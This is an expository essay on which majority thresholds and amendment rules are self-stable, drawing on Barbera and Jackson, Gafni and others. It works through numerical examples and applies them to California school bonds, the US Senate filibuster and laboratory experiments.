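The model is older than the question of self-stability. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a political community should have to agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. Rae conjectured that simple majority would satisfy people best, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Critique and comment*. In 1972 Badger and Curtis proved that simple majority maximizes the sum of voters' expected utilities when voters differ in how likely they are to favor change.

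Barbera and Jackson give a much shorter proof. However the voters divide, siding with the larger camp satisfies the most people. Simple majority always does this, so it must also do best on average. When n is even, a threshold of n/2 does equally well, because a tie has no smaller camp. Every other threshold sometimes sides with the smaller camp.

It follows that nobody can gain from a move away from simple majority unless someone else loses. So at least one voter always prefers a threshold no lower than simple majority, and at least one prefers a threshold no higher. But this doesn't make simple majority self-stable, because the voters who would gain from another threshold may be numerous enough to adopt it, even if their gains are smaller than the other voters' losses.

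### Five voters with no self-stable threshold

Barbera and Jackson's example of this has five voters. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each have a p of 1/2, voter 4 has 3/8 and voter 5 has 3/16.

Take voter 1 first. The chance that none of the other four favors the change is 1/2 × 1/2 × 5/8 × 13/16, or 65/512. Similar sums give chances of 184/512 for exactly one, 182/512 for two, 72/512 for three and 9/512 for all four. Under a threshold of 2, the formula gives

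U(2) = 1/2 × (184 + 182 + 72 + 9)/512 + 1/2 × (65 + 184)/512 = 696/1024,

which is 68.0%. Under a threshold of 3 the result is 694/1024, or 67.8%, and the other thresholds do worse. So voter 1 prefers 2, by a hair. The same calculation for everyone gives these chances of getting one's way:

| Threshold | Voters 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Expected number satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
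| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 2.38 |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% | 3.11 |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 3.47 |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 3.22 |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% | 2.98 |

The preferred thresholds are 2 for the first three voters, 3 for voter 4 and 4 for voter 5. None of the five thresholds can last:

- Under 5, all five voters prefer 4, so even a unanimity requirement falls.
- Under 4, voters 1 to 4 prefer 3, and four votes are enough.
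- Under 3, voters 1 to 3 prefer 2, and three votes are enough.
- Under 2, voters 4 and 5 prefer 3, and two votes are enough. (The working papers name voters 3 and 4 here, but voter 3 prefers 2.)
- Under 1, everyone prefers 2.

The group therefore ends up alternating between thresholds of 2 and 3. When voters 1 to 3 lower the threshold from 3 to 2, each of them gains only a fifth of a percentage point, while voter 4 loses 11 points and voter 5 loses 25.

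Barbera and Jackson correctly stress that such failures are not freak cases, since they persist when the probabilities change slightly. In this example, though, the changes have to be quite small. If the probabilities for voters 4 and 5 stay fixed, the failure occurs only when the first three voters' shared p is between about 0.493 and 0.529. Below that range, those three voters prefer a threshold of 3, and simple majority is self-stable. Above it, voter 5 prefers unanimity and can keep it in place alone.

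Barbera and Jackson prove that if a society has no self-stable threshold, replacing each p with 1 − p gives a society that has one. Societies without one therefore make up less than half of all possible combinations of probabilities. In the example, the replacement gives the voters probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/8 and 13/16, and their preferred thresholds become 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Now 4 is self-stable, because only two voters want to lower it and they would need four votes. If the probabilities are symmetric around one half, with a voter at 0.7 for every voter at 0.3 and so on, simple majority itself is self-stable.

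### Societies with two camps

A society can lack a self-stable threshold only if it has at least three different values of p. If it has only two, at least one threshold is self-stable, though it may not be simple majority.

Suppose that four conservatives each favor a change with probability p = 0.01, and six reformers each favor it with p = 0.99. If exactly three people favor the change, they are probably all reformers, and a given reformer has a chance of just under one half of being among them. If exactly four favor it, the chance is nearly two thirds. The reformers therefore prefer a threshold of 4, and by similar reasoning the conservatives prefer 8.

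Thresholds below 4 or above 8 are not self-stable, because everyone prefers 4 to anything lower and 8 to anything higher. Thresholds of 5 and 6 are not self-stable either, because the six reformers have enough votes to lower them to 4, and the four conservatives have enough votes to raise a threshold of 4. Only 7 and 8 are self-stable. The reformers are one vote short of lowering a threshold of 7, and the conservatives, who prefer 8, are three votes short of raising it.

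The reformers end up worse off. Under simple majority, which is 6 here, each of them gets their way about 95% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 4 raises that to 99%, so they vote for it. But the conservatives then have enough votes to raise it to 8, under which a reformer gets their way about 1% of the time. The model's voters compare only two thresholds at a time and don't anticipate the second change.

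Barbera and Jackson prove that a society of two camps always has a self-stable threshold. There could be none only if each camp were big enough to vote out the threshold the other prefers, and this cannot happen. If the members of one camp are likely enough to support change that they want a low threshold, the members of the other are unlikely enough to support it that they want a high one, which turns out to be too high for the first camp to vote out.

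A society can also have several self-stable thresholds with gaps between them. With five conservatives and eleven reformers, and the same probabilities as before, the self-stable thresholds are 6, 12, 13 and 14. Five conservatives cannot raise a threshold of 6, and eleven reformers cannot lower one of 12. A group that starts at 6 will keep making changes easily, while one that starts at 12 will hardly make any, although their members have exactly the same opinions. Barbera and Jackson offer no theory of which threshold a group will reach, and say only that it will tend to stay at a self-stable one once it gets there.

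### Ruling out thresholds below a majority

The problem in the five-voter society is the threshold of 2, which lets two people overrule three. If the group allows only thresholds of 3 or more, the first three voters have to settle for 3, which voter 4 already wants, so simple majority survives.

In general, a group that considers only thresholds of simple majority or higher can find one that survives a vote under itself. Voters who would have preferred a lower threshold now like simple majority best. Preferences are still single-peaked, so the group can line up its members' preferred thresholds and take the median. At most half of the members want a lower threshold than the median and at most half want a higher one, but replacing it under its own rule takes more than half.

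Such a ban can also be justified for independent reasons. If ten voters are evenly split and the threshold is five, one half can adopt a change and the other half can then reverse it, and so on indefinitely. Barbera and Jackson note, however, that some decisions, such as declaring war or granting tenure, are hard to reverse, and that whoever controls the agenda may keep a reversal from coming to a vote.

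But the ban can also block a low threshold that most of the group wants. Suppose two of seven voters have a p of 1/4 and the other five have a p of 1/2. The two prefer a threshold of 5, the five prefer 3, and 3 is the only self-stable threshold. (The 2002 working paper gives this example with 0.3 instead of 1/4, but at 0.3 the five prefer 4.) If the group bans thresholds below 4, simple majority becomes self-stable only because five of the seven cannot vote for what they prefer. The group must also be able to keep the ban in place. Barbera and Jackson point out that few constitutions contain one, and a large enough majority could usually repeal it.

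### Why the results differ from Koray's

Koray found that only dictatorships pass his test, but most societies in this model have a self-stable threshold without needing a dictator. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* showed that comparing a voting rule with one challenger at a time cannot explain the difference.

Part of the explanation is the advantage of the status quo, which lets a threshold of 8 among ten voters survive with only four supporters. Another part is that the only rivals here are other thresholds. Preferences over thresholds are single-peaked, so majority votes among them cannot cycle, unlike votes among Koray's rules.

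The five-voter society therefore fails for a different reason than the rules in Koray's theorem do. A majority of its members prefer 2 to every other threshold, so majority vote produces a clear winner. But once 2 is in force, a minority of two can remove it. If changing the threshold always took three votes, 2 would last.

Abe (2025) applies the same test in *Core thresholds of symmetric majority voting games* without assuming that preferences over thresholds come from probabilities of favoring change, and argues that committees need a separate threshold for changing the threshold. Considering only thresholds also means counting every vote equally. Gafni finds that simple majority can become unstable when the alternatives include rules that give some voters more power than others.

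### Two options, independent votes and equal stakes

A threshold applies only to yes-or-no votes. If several changes are possible, the result also depends on which ones people propose and in what order. Barbera and Jackson take this agenda as given.

If voters' opinions are not independent, their preferences over thresholds may not have a single peak. Suppose three of five voters belong to a party and always vote together, and that the party and the two outsiders are each equally likely to favor or oppose a change. If exactly two people favor it, they must be the outsiders. If exactly three do, they must be the party. An outsider therefore wants a change to pass with two supporters but not with three, which cannot happen when opinions are independent. Under simple majority the party decides everything, and an outsider gets their way half the time, compared with 5/8 of the time under a threshold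 of either 2 or 4. The outsiders' preferences dip in the middle, so the argument that relied on a single peak no longer applies. Barbera and Jackson reply that some natural kinds of correlation do preserve the single peak.

The argument that simple majority is the best rule overall holds more generally. It compares the sizes of the two camps in each possible split, so it doesn't depend on how likely the splits are or why people agree. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, note that it therefore extends to any pattern of correlation, provided everyone has the same amount at stake.

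Unequal stakes are a more serious problem. If each opponent of a change would lose twice as much as each supporter would gain, the group does best overall by requiring more than two thirds of the votes. Rae recognized that such an imbalance, which he called positional preferences, could justify a threshold other than simple majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, when stakes differ from person to person, total utility is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

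Schmitz and Tröger consider groups whose members all have the same prospects in advance but may care more when they are in a minority. Suppose that whenever three voters split two to one, the lone voter has three times as much at stake as each of the others. Following the majority satisfies stakes worth 2, while tossing a coin satisfies 2.5 on average. In such a group, a rule that follows only large majorities and otherwise tosses a coin can give every member better prospects.

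Unequal stakes also affect self-stability. In Barbera and Jackson's model, preferences over thresholds remain single-peaked if some voters care more about getting a change they want than about stopping one they don't. But a self-stable threshold is no longer guaranteed when there are two camps. The division between conservatives and reformers holds only under further conditions, for instance if the voters who are likelier to favor change also care relatively more about getting it.

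The model also treats votes on the threshold separately from votes on particular changes, but real groups often face both at once. Barbera and Jackson describe eight voters, of whom three almost never favor change, two are close to evenly balanced and three almost always favor it. A threshold of 5 is self-stable. Now suppose both balanced voters and two of the three reformers support a pending change, which leaves it one vote short. Lowering the threshold to 4 would let the change pass, so all four supporters may vote to lower it. The third reformer opposes this change but expects to gain from a lower threshold in later decisions. If that voter cares enough about the future to accept the loss now, there are five votes to lower the threshold, which is enough.

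## A separate threshold for changing the threshold

The five-voter society that kept switching between thresholds of 2 and 3 would stop if changing the threshold required more votes than an ordinary decision. If a change required four votes, simple majority would last, because only three voters want to lower the threshold. Barbera and Jackson suggest that this kind of instability helps explain why so many societies have special rules for changing their voting rules.

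They describe such an arrangement with a pair of thresholds, (s, S). The group needs s votes to make an ordinary decision and S votes to replace s. This *two-threshold constitution* is self-stable if, for every other threshold s′, fewer than S voters have U(s′) > U(s). A single threshold that governs its own replacement is the special case in which S equals s. The test covers only challenges to s, not whether voters would prefer a different S.

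### Constitutions that survive in every society

Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has self-stable constitutions of two kinds. One uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule. The other sets the threshold for ordinary decisions at the median of the voters' preferred thresholds, and the threshold for changing it can be anything from a simple majority up.

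Both proofs are short. No other threshold is better for everyone than simple majority, so at least one voter will always block a change that requires unanimity. And the voters who want a threshold above the median are not a majority, nor are those who want one below it.

Pairing simple majority with unanimity works for any group, so designers don't need to know what its members think. They do need to know this for a constitution based on the median, which may fit one generation of voters but not the next.

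Almost no other pair works in every society. If all voters are equally likely to favor change, they all want simple majority and will vote unanimously to replace nearly anything else. (With an even number of voters, a threshold of exactly half also survives under unanimity.)

S can't be much lower than unanimity either if s is simple majority. Suppose that nine of ten voters each favor a change with probability 0.99, and the tenth does with probability 0.01. If exactly five people favor a change, they are almost certainly all from the nine, so each of the nine has about a 5/9 chance of being among them. All nine therefore prefer a threshold of five votes to one of six, and only a unanimity requirement stops them from lowering it.

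When the number of voters, n, is odd, n − 1 votes is a high enough requirement for changing the threshold. If exactly (n − 1)/2 voters favor a change, the voters' chances of being among them add up to (n − 1)/2. At most n − 2 voters can therefore have a chance above one half, so at least two will oppose a lower threshold.

### Majority rule with a two-thirds requirement

Many constitutions use simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments. Barbera and Jackson show that the two-thirds requirement can fail to protect simple majority from being replaced. In the society of five conservatives and eleven reformers, each conservative favors a change with probability 0.01 and each reformer with probability 0.99. A simple majority of the 16 members is 9 votes, and two thirds is 11. The reformers prefer a threshold of 6 for ordinary decisions, and their 11 votes are just enough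 to adopt it.

In this example, lowering the threshold to 6 changes the result in fewer than 2 decisions out of 10,000, because eleven reformers can almost always find nine votes. But the same failure occurs with less extreme opinions. If the probabilities are 0.05 for the conservatives and 0.6 for the reformers, the reformers still prefer 6. Moving from 9 to 6 then raises each reformer's chance of getting their way by about 14 percentage points and lowers each conservative's by about 57.

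The arrangement holds when opinions are not too skewed. Let zᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) be voter i's odds of favoring a change. For an even number of voters, Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority with amendment threshold S is self-stable if

S > (number of voters whose zᵢ is at least a weighted average of the other voters' odds) > n − S.

The voters in the middle term are those with at least an even chance of being among the supporters when exactly half the group favors a change. Only they could want a threshold below simple majority. Under the condition, they have fewer than the S votes needed to lower the threshold, and the other voters have too few to raise it.

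With a two-thirds requirement, between one third and two thirds of the voters should have above-average odds. The society of sixteen misses this range by one voter. If one reformer became a conservative, ten people would want a lower threshold, but they would need eleven votes. Eight conservatives and eight reformers would keep simple majority however far apart they were, so extreme opinions are not in themselves the problem.

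### School bonds in California

California had the opposite arrangement. Local school bonds needed a two-thirds vote, but changing that threshold took only a simple majority. Proposition 39 could therefore lower it to 55% in November 2000 with 53.4% of the vote.

The difference between the two thresholds affected many elections. Education Week (2000) reported that of the 776 local school bond measures voted on since 1986, 40% received more than half of the vote but less than two thirds, and only 6% did not receive a majority. The other 54% or so passed. In the first elections under the 55% requirement, about 90% passed, according to the California Planning & Development Report. The California Budget Project calculated that 68% of the bond measures defeated between 1986 and 2000 would have passed under Proposition 39.

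Barbera and Jackson call a two-thirds rule that half the voters can amend "inherently unstable", but under their own theorem such a rule lasts if the median voter wants two thirds. California's voters were reluctant to give up a supermajority entirely. In March 2000 they had rejected Proposition 26, which would have lowered the requirement to a simple majority.

A median voter who preferred a threshold near 55% would explain why voters rejected 50% and then accepted 55%. But the two votes differed in other ways. Education Week reported that many observers blamed the first defeat on outside factors such as high Republican turnout, and Proposition 39 included accountability requirements for school districts, according to the California State Treasurer's summary.

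### The US Senate

Barbera and Jackson describe the US Senate as roughly a (60%, 67%) constitution. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but opponents can prolong debate indefinitely (the filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. A change to the Senate's rules also needs only a simple majority to pass, but ending debate on it takes two thirds, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Procedures for Considering Changes in Senate Rules* (2013).

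The Service's *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress* reports that reformers have complained of a "Catch-22" because the rule on ending debate protects itself from amendment. They argue that the US Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules, implicitly by majority vote. But the Senate has amended the rule under its existing rules, according to *Proposals to Change the Operation of Cloture* (2010). In 1975 it lowered the requirement for ending debate from two thirds of those voting to three fifths of all senators, but kept the two-thirds requirement for changes to the rules.

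More recent majorities have used a shortcut known as the nuclear option. The Senate is the final judge of what its rules mean, so a simple majority can establish a new interpretation without changing the text. *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress* (2016) describes this as indirectly amending the rules. In 2013 the Senate used this method to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, and in 2017 it extended the change to Supreme Court nominations.

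In September 2025, Senate Republicans wanted to confirm many nominees in a single vote. PBS's *How Republicans are trying to change Senate rules* describes how they first obtained a ruling that this violated the rules and then voted to overrule it. The vote was 53 to 45, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate Republicans invoke nuclear option to change nomination rules*.

In practice, then, the Senate is closer to a (60, 51) constitution. By Barbera and Jackson's theorem, the 60-vote threshold for legislation should last only as long as no majority wants to replace it. Recent events fit that prediction. President Trump has urged Senate Republicans to end the legislative filibuster, as Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports, but it remains in place. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and need 51 votes to abolish it, so they can lose at most five. At least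 four members of their caucus publicly oppose abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026).

The Senate also fits the model less well because Barbera and Jackson's voters choose a threshold before they know which side they will take, while senators have changed theirs during particular disputes. Such changes cannot succeed under a single threshold of at least a majority, but when S is lower than s, a group too small to win under the existing rule can still be large enough to replace it.

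### Requiring the higher of the two thresholds

Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021), in *How to Amend a Constitution?*, cite the nuclear option as an example of this opportunism. They propose that the number of votes needed for an amendment should depend on both the current threshold and the proposed one.

Their *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (2020) gives the fullest account of the idea. It begins with a group that has no rule but agrees on some conditions for one. The rule must accept or reject every proposal. Extra approvals must never turn acceptance into rejection, and all voters must count equally. The rule must also never accept two incompatible proposals, meaning two that no voter may approve together. If half of the votes were enough, each half of the group could pass a proposal incompatible with the other's, so the threshold has to be more than half. The final condition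 is that the group start with the lowest threshold allowed, which is a simple majority.

Members may then want a higher threshold. Abramowitz and colleagues assume that each member has an ideal threshold and approves a change only if it moves toward that ideal without going past it. An amendment must pass under the current threshold and, by a condition called *posterior consistency*, under the new one as well. It therefore needs enough votes to meet the higher of the two, which is the new threshold for an increase and the current one for a decrease.

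For example, suppose nine members start with simple majority, which is 5 votes, and have these ideal thresholds:

| Ideal threshold | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Five members would approve a move from 5 to 7. If the change only had to meet the old threshold, those five could impose a rule that would take seven votes to undo. Posterior consistency blocks this, because five votes are not enough under a threshold of 7. A move to 6 succeeds, because seven members would approve it and only six votes are needed.

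Several amendments may meet these conditions at once, and Abramowitz and colleagues consider two ways to choose among them. Under their *Condorcet amendment rule*, the group adopts the amendment that no majority would trade for another permitted one, which is the one furthest from the current threshold. Under the *conservative amendment rule*, it adopts the nearest one and then repeats the process. If the group starts from simple majority, both rules lead to the same threshold (6 in the example), which is the largest number k such that at least k members want a threshold of k or more.

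This is lower than the median ideal of 7, so the procedure gives most members a lower threshold than they want. In return, those who wanted to stay at 5 have little ground for complaint, because the amendment received seven votes and their own preferred threshold required only five. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) show in *Social Mechanism Design* that amendment procedures of this kind can achieve universal acceptance.

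The same reasoning does not make it easier to lower a threshold that is already too high. If the nine members had started with unanimity, the two who prefer it could have kept it forever. Proposition 39 would also have failed under this procedure, because it would have needed two thirds of the vote.

### Stability and the power to correct mistakes

An amendment threshold protects a bad voting rule as much as a good one. Suppose the society of five conservatives and eleven reformers, with the original probabilities, has an ordinary threshold of 14, which the conservatives prefer. Almost no change passes, and on average about 5 of the 16 voters get their way, compared with about 11 under simple majority. If amendments need unanimity, a single conservative can keep the threshold at 14. If amendments need two thirds, the eleven reformers can lower it, but they could also replace simple majority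 if that were the ordinary rule.

A high S is relatively safe when it protects simple majority and everyone has the same amount at stake. If it protects a much higher s, it risks locking in a rule that serves only a few.

Even when changing a threshold requires unanimity, voters may agree to lower it. To apply an argument from Gafni, suppose thirty voters form three equal blocs. On each decision, two blocs favor a change and the third opposes it, and each bloc is equally likely to be the opponent. With a threshold of 21 or more, every change fails and each voter loses two decisions out of three on average. With a threshold of 20, each voter wins two out of three, so all thirty would vote to lower the threshold to 20. Gafni also points to the European Union, whose members agreed in the Treaty of Lisbon to move many policy areas from unanimity to qualified majority.

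When a change would not benefit everyone, those who want it may bypass the amendment rule. Gafni is skeptical of two-threshold constitutions partly for this reason. Whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers under the ordinary rule may be able to make the amendment rule ineffective in practice.

Abramowitz and colleagues call an amendment a *revolution* if it has enough votes under the new rule but not under the old one. The adoption of the United States Constitution roughly fits this description. Amending the Articles of Confederation required the consent of all thirteen states, but the Constitution that replaced them needed only nine to take effect.

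## Unequal votes, private information and foresight

The voters in Barbera and Jackson's model have one vote each, do not yet know which side they will take, care only about getting their way, and judge each new threshold as if it would last. Under these assumptions, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold when an odd number of voters are all equally likely to favor change. This result can easily fail when the assumptions change. A much more robust result is that simple majority is self-stable in every society when amendments need unanimity.

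### When some votes can count for more

In a club of five members who are each as likely to favor a change as to oppose it, each member gets their way 68.8% of the time under simple majority, and no other threshold does better. But three of them could propose that only their own votes count, with two of the three enough to pass a change. Each of the three would then get their way 75% of the time, and the other two 50%. Under simple majority, the three have enough votes to adopt this rule, even though it lowers the expected number of members who get their way from 3.44 to 3.25.

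Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, studied rules that can give members different numbers of votes, and found that only a few rules of a very particular form are self-stable. Gafni asked which of these rules survive whatever the members jointly expect, provided that indifferent members vote to keep the existing rule. There are three kinds:

- a dictatorship;
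- a majority vote among three members that ignores everyone else;
- a rule under which a change needs the support of one particular member and at least one of that member's designated partners.

Gafni notes that Azrieli and Kim had identified exactly the same rules, although they assumed independent opinions and allowed any rule as a rival, including rules that use chance.

A dictator has nothing to gain from a new rule. Under the other two kinds, replacing the rule takes the votes of two members who already get their way whenever they agree. No new rule can make both better off, because when they disagree, any result that pleases one disappoints the other.

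In larger groups, the number of members whose votes count can shrink in stages. In a club of seven, each member gets their way 65.6% of the time under simple majority. Four members can adopt a rule that counts only their own votes and requires three of the four to pass a change, which raises their figure to 68.8%. Three of those four can then exclude the fourth and reach 75%.

Even majority rule among three members can be voted out if indifferent members might support a new rule. Two of the three could propose that either of them may pass a change alone. Each would gain when only they favored a change and lose when only the other did, so they are indifferent if both are equally likely to favor change. If both vote yes anyway, the proposal passes. Gafni proves that when every member is equally likely to favor or oppose a change and indifferent members may vote either way, dictatorship is the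 only stable rule among those under which extra support never hurts and a unanimous group always prevails. The result depends on exact indifference. In this example, any difference between the two members' chances of favoring change would make one of them oppose the proposal.

### Knowing which side one is on

Jeong and Kim's *Stable Constitutions* (2023) considers voters who know their own position on the coming decision but not other people's. According to Hermida-Rivera's *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025), Jeong and Kim found that constitutions are quite robust at this stage. When all votes count equally, the same constitutions are stable as when everyone's position is public, but they differ from those that are stable before anyone knows their own position.

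Other people's positions matter so little here because supporters of a change want a lower threshold and opponents want a higher one, regardless of what they know about the others. If the threshold is at least a majority, a side with enough votes to replace it can already get the outcome it wants without doing so, just as when all positions are public.

This reasoning also explains why almost any rule can be stable under some expectations. If members expect a single decision and know how everyone will vote on it, a vote on the rule becomes a vote on the decision. Gafni proves that if two opposing sides can never both win under a rule, that rule is stable for some shared expectation.

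Simple majority is less stable if the members foresee several decisions. Suppose that five members expect three changes. Two of them favor all three changes, and each of the other three favors a different one. Simple majority passes every change by 3 votes to 2, so each of the last three members loses two of the three decisions. A threshold of 4 would block all three changes, and each of these members would win two of the three decisions. Together they have the three votes needed to adopt the higher threshold. Gafni shows that this can happen in any group with an odd number of members above three, even if all votes must count equally. The stability of simple majority in the basic model therefore depends partly on the assumption that opinions are independent.

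### When members want power

A group writing a constitution may have little idea what it will vote on. Hermida-Rivera suggests that its members might then simply seek power, and places four conditions on how they rank voting rules:

- No rule is better than another for some members without being worse for others.
- Only a member's position in the rule matters, not the member's name.
- Members are indifferent among all rules that give them no influence.
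- Members prefer any influence to none.

Most of the standard indices of voting power rank rules in a way that meets these conditions.

In Hermida-Rivera's test, a *minimal winning coalition* is a group that can pass a change but could not if any member left. A rule fails the test if some other rule is better for at least one member of such a coalition and worse for none. Barbera and Jackson require every member of the winning side to gain, but Hermida-Rivera argues that those who gain could compensate those who are indifferent.

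Every rule with only one minimal winning coalition survives this test, and every rule that survives gives at least one member a veto. Under any threshold short of unanimity, the group can pass a change over any one member's objection, so nobody has a veto. Unanimity is therefore the only threshold that survives.

In the five-member club, members who want power would adopt a rule that members in the basic model, who want decisions to go their way, would reject. Suppose three members propose a rule under which a change needs all three of their votes and nobody else's. If power is a share of a fixed total, each of the three would increase their share from a fifth to a third. But each would get their way only 62.5% of the time, down from 68.8% under simple majority.

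The first condition largely explains why unanimity does so well. Under this condition, a member can gain power only at another's expense, which leaves out the possibility that everyone loses from deadlock. In Gafni's example of three equal blocs, all thirty voters would give up unanimity because it blocks too many changes they want.

Gafni also considers members who benefit from both a share of the group's resources and correct decisions. The ruling group divides the resources equally and decides by majority, and each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If members care only about resources, no ruling group larger than two can last, because a bare majority of it can always exclude the rest. If they care only about correct decisions, the stable group includes everyone, or everyone but one if the total is even, because larger groups make fewer mistakes.

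Between these extremes, several group sizes can be stable. In one of Gafni's cases, where each member is right 60% of the time and resources have a weight of 0.6, a dictator, a small group and a committee of 217 are all stable. Which one a society ends up with depends on where it starts. Gafni suggests that if AI made individuals better at judging decisions, the stable group might be much smaller, since extra members would add less.

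### Are political parties the real voters?

Hermida-Rivera applies the same test to constitutions with separate rules for ordinary decisions and amendments. The amendment rule must also survive the test, since most constitutions let that rule be used to amend itself. A constitution fails if no player can veto amendments. A constitution that requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments therefore always fails if each legislator is a separate player.

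The result can change if the players are parties. In China's 13th National People's Congress, the Communist Party held 2,119 of 2,980 seats, more than the two thirds needed for amendments. It alone controlled both ordinary decisions and amendments, so the constitution passes the test. In the United States, neither main party controls enough of Congress and the state legislatures to amend the Constitution alone. Each can therefore veto an amendment, so this constitution passes too. The test is inconclusive for the United Nations Charter. All 193 members can influence ordinary votes, but only the five permanent members of the Security Council can each block an amendment alone.

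Hermida-Rivera concludes that political parties have evolved to make otherwise unstable constitutions stable. The examples support the weaker claim that disciplined parties can make a constitution harder to change, but they don't show that parties arose or survived for this reason. The argument also depends on parties voting as blocs, and the divisions in the US Senate over the filibuster suggest that they don't always do so.

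### When members look ahead

A group whose members look ahead may keep a rule that each of them would like to replace. This can happen in Barbera and Jackson's five-voter society, which has no self-stable threshold. All five voters prefer a threshold of 4 to unanimity. But once 4 is in force, four of them have the votes to lower it to 3, which the most conservative voter likes less than unanimity. If that voter foresees this, they will veto the change from unanimity to 4.

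Foresight also keeps simple majority in place here. The three voters who would lower the threshold from 3 to 2 can foresee that the other two would restore it, so they would gain nothing lasting.

Thresholds 3 and 5 together form what game theorists call a *stable set*. Neither can replace the other, and each threshold outside the set can be replaced by at least one of them. Kultti and Miettinen applied this idea to majority thresholds in *Stable set and voting rules* (2007). According to Hermida-Rivera, they proved that with infinitely many voters there is always exactly one stable set, and that it contains every self-stable threshold. Their 2009 paper, *Stability of Constitutions*, instead adds more levels of amendment rules.

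*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008; published as an article in 2012) develops a general theory of choices in which today's decision also determines who will have power over later ones. It explains why a group may resist an improvement because of the further changes it would bring. For example, a ruling elite might prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one, because secure property rights would encourage investment. But if the new parliament would later abolish the elite's privileges, the elite may keep the absolute monarchy, even though everyone would be better off under a constitutional monarchy that lasted.

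Foresight can also prevent a group from narrowing. In the club of seven, the member whom the other three would later exclude has good reason to oppose the first step. Foresight does not prevent narrowing in the club of five, because the three members who take over reach a stable rule at once.

Gafni tested foresight by computer on all 80 weighted majority rules for four voters and all 1,683 for five, with each voter equally likely to favor or oppose a change. In both cases, some rules were stable only because voters looked ahead. Some of these had a higher product of the voters' chances of getting their way, a common measure of fairness, than the rules that were stable without foresight, and at least as high a sum of those chances. Gafni has no general result for larger groups.

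### The young and the old

The basic model also assumes that the voters who choose a threshold will live under it and that their interests won't change. Messner and Polborn's *Voting on Majority Rules* (2004) considers reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. Older voters have less time to enjoy them, so they support fewer reforms.

Suppose a council has nine members, aged 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 65, and support for a reform always starts with the youngest. Simple majority then makes the 45-year-old decisive. The council is choosing a threshold for votes in ten years, when two new members, aged 25 and 30, will have replaced the two oldest. Today's 45-year-old will then be 55 and the seventh youngest, and so wants a threshold of 7, which lets reforms pass only if people of that age support them. Today's 25-year-old will be the third youngest and so wants a threshold of 3.

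The seven members who will still be there want thresholds from 3 to 9, so the median is 6. They prefer 6 to simple majority by 4 votes to 3. Simple majority loses even though every member goes through the same stages of life, because the members who will still be voting later will be older by then. Messner and Polborn likewise find that voters choose a supermajority for future decisions.

### What unanimity still protects

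Simple majority is much more stable if changing it requires everyone's consent. Gafni proves that with an odd number of voters, this arrangement is stable whatever expectation the voters share, even if their opinions are correlated and the alternatives include unequal votes. This is because, as in the basic model, no other rule satisfies more people, so the voters cannot all expect to gain from switching.

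The same holds for unequal votes if the rule always sides with the camp that has more votes. The argument then works with each member's satisfaction weighted by their votes. Unanimity can therefore protect an unequal rule just as well as an equal one. Hermida-Rivera's power-seeking members would also keep simple majority if amendments needed unanimity, since any new distribution of power would leave someone with less.

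But Gafni's result requires the members to have the same expectations. If three members each expected to be the only supporter of the next change, all three would vote to replace simple majority with a threshold of one vote. At least two of them would be wrong, but the change would pass even if it required unanimity.

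## Whether people judge voting rules by expected outcomes

Most of the results so far assume that people rank voting rules by what they expect to get from them. Koray's voters consider only the option each rule would choose in the decision at hand, while Barbera and Jackson's consider how often they can expect to get their way in later decisions. Real people may also have views about the rules themselves, regardless of what they stand to gain.

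These motives can favor different rules. In Koray and Slinko's three-voter example, the first two voters preferred the first voter's dictatorship to the Borda rule because it gave them both their favorite option. But if the group will keep using the rule, the second voter has reason to hesitate, since the first may want something different next time. The first voter gains from the dictatorship either way, so if that voter rejects it, the reason must be a principle or concern for the other two.

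### Choosing a rule after learning one's interests

In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) gave people nearly this choice in a laboratory. In each of 15 rounds, groups of five chose between a status quo that paid nothing and a change that could bring each member from a loss of €7 to a gain of €7. Members knew their own amount but not the others'. Each member proposed how many votes the change should need to pass, the computer selected one member's proposal, and the group voted under that rule.

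A member could propose a threshold that would let them decide the matter alone if the computer picked it. Someone who disliked the change could propose unanimity and vote against the change, and someone who liked it could propose a threshold of one vote and vote in favor.

The 45 participants passed up this power in 25% of their proposals. They did so about 36% of the time when they had 50 cents or less at stake, and about 17% of the time when they had €1 or more. But when they voted on the change itself, only 4% of their votes went against their own interest.

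Gains and losses were equally likely in this experiment, so simple majority was also the best threshold for the group. Participants who proposed it may have cared about the others' payoffs or liked majority rule for its own sake. To tell these motives apart, Engelmann and Grüner ran a second version with 55 people, in which each member had a 20% chance of gaining €14 from the change and otherwise lost €1. The group then did best if a single vote was enough to pass the change.

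A member who would lose €1 could propose a threshold of one vote instead of blocking the change. If everyone voted in their own interest, this would cost that member 59 cents on average and give the other four a combined €9.64. Members in this position still demanded unanimity in 56% of their proposals, while 19% were for a threshold of one vote and 9% for simple majority. Concern for the group's total payoff therefore explains more of the unselfish proposals than attachment to majority rule does.

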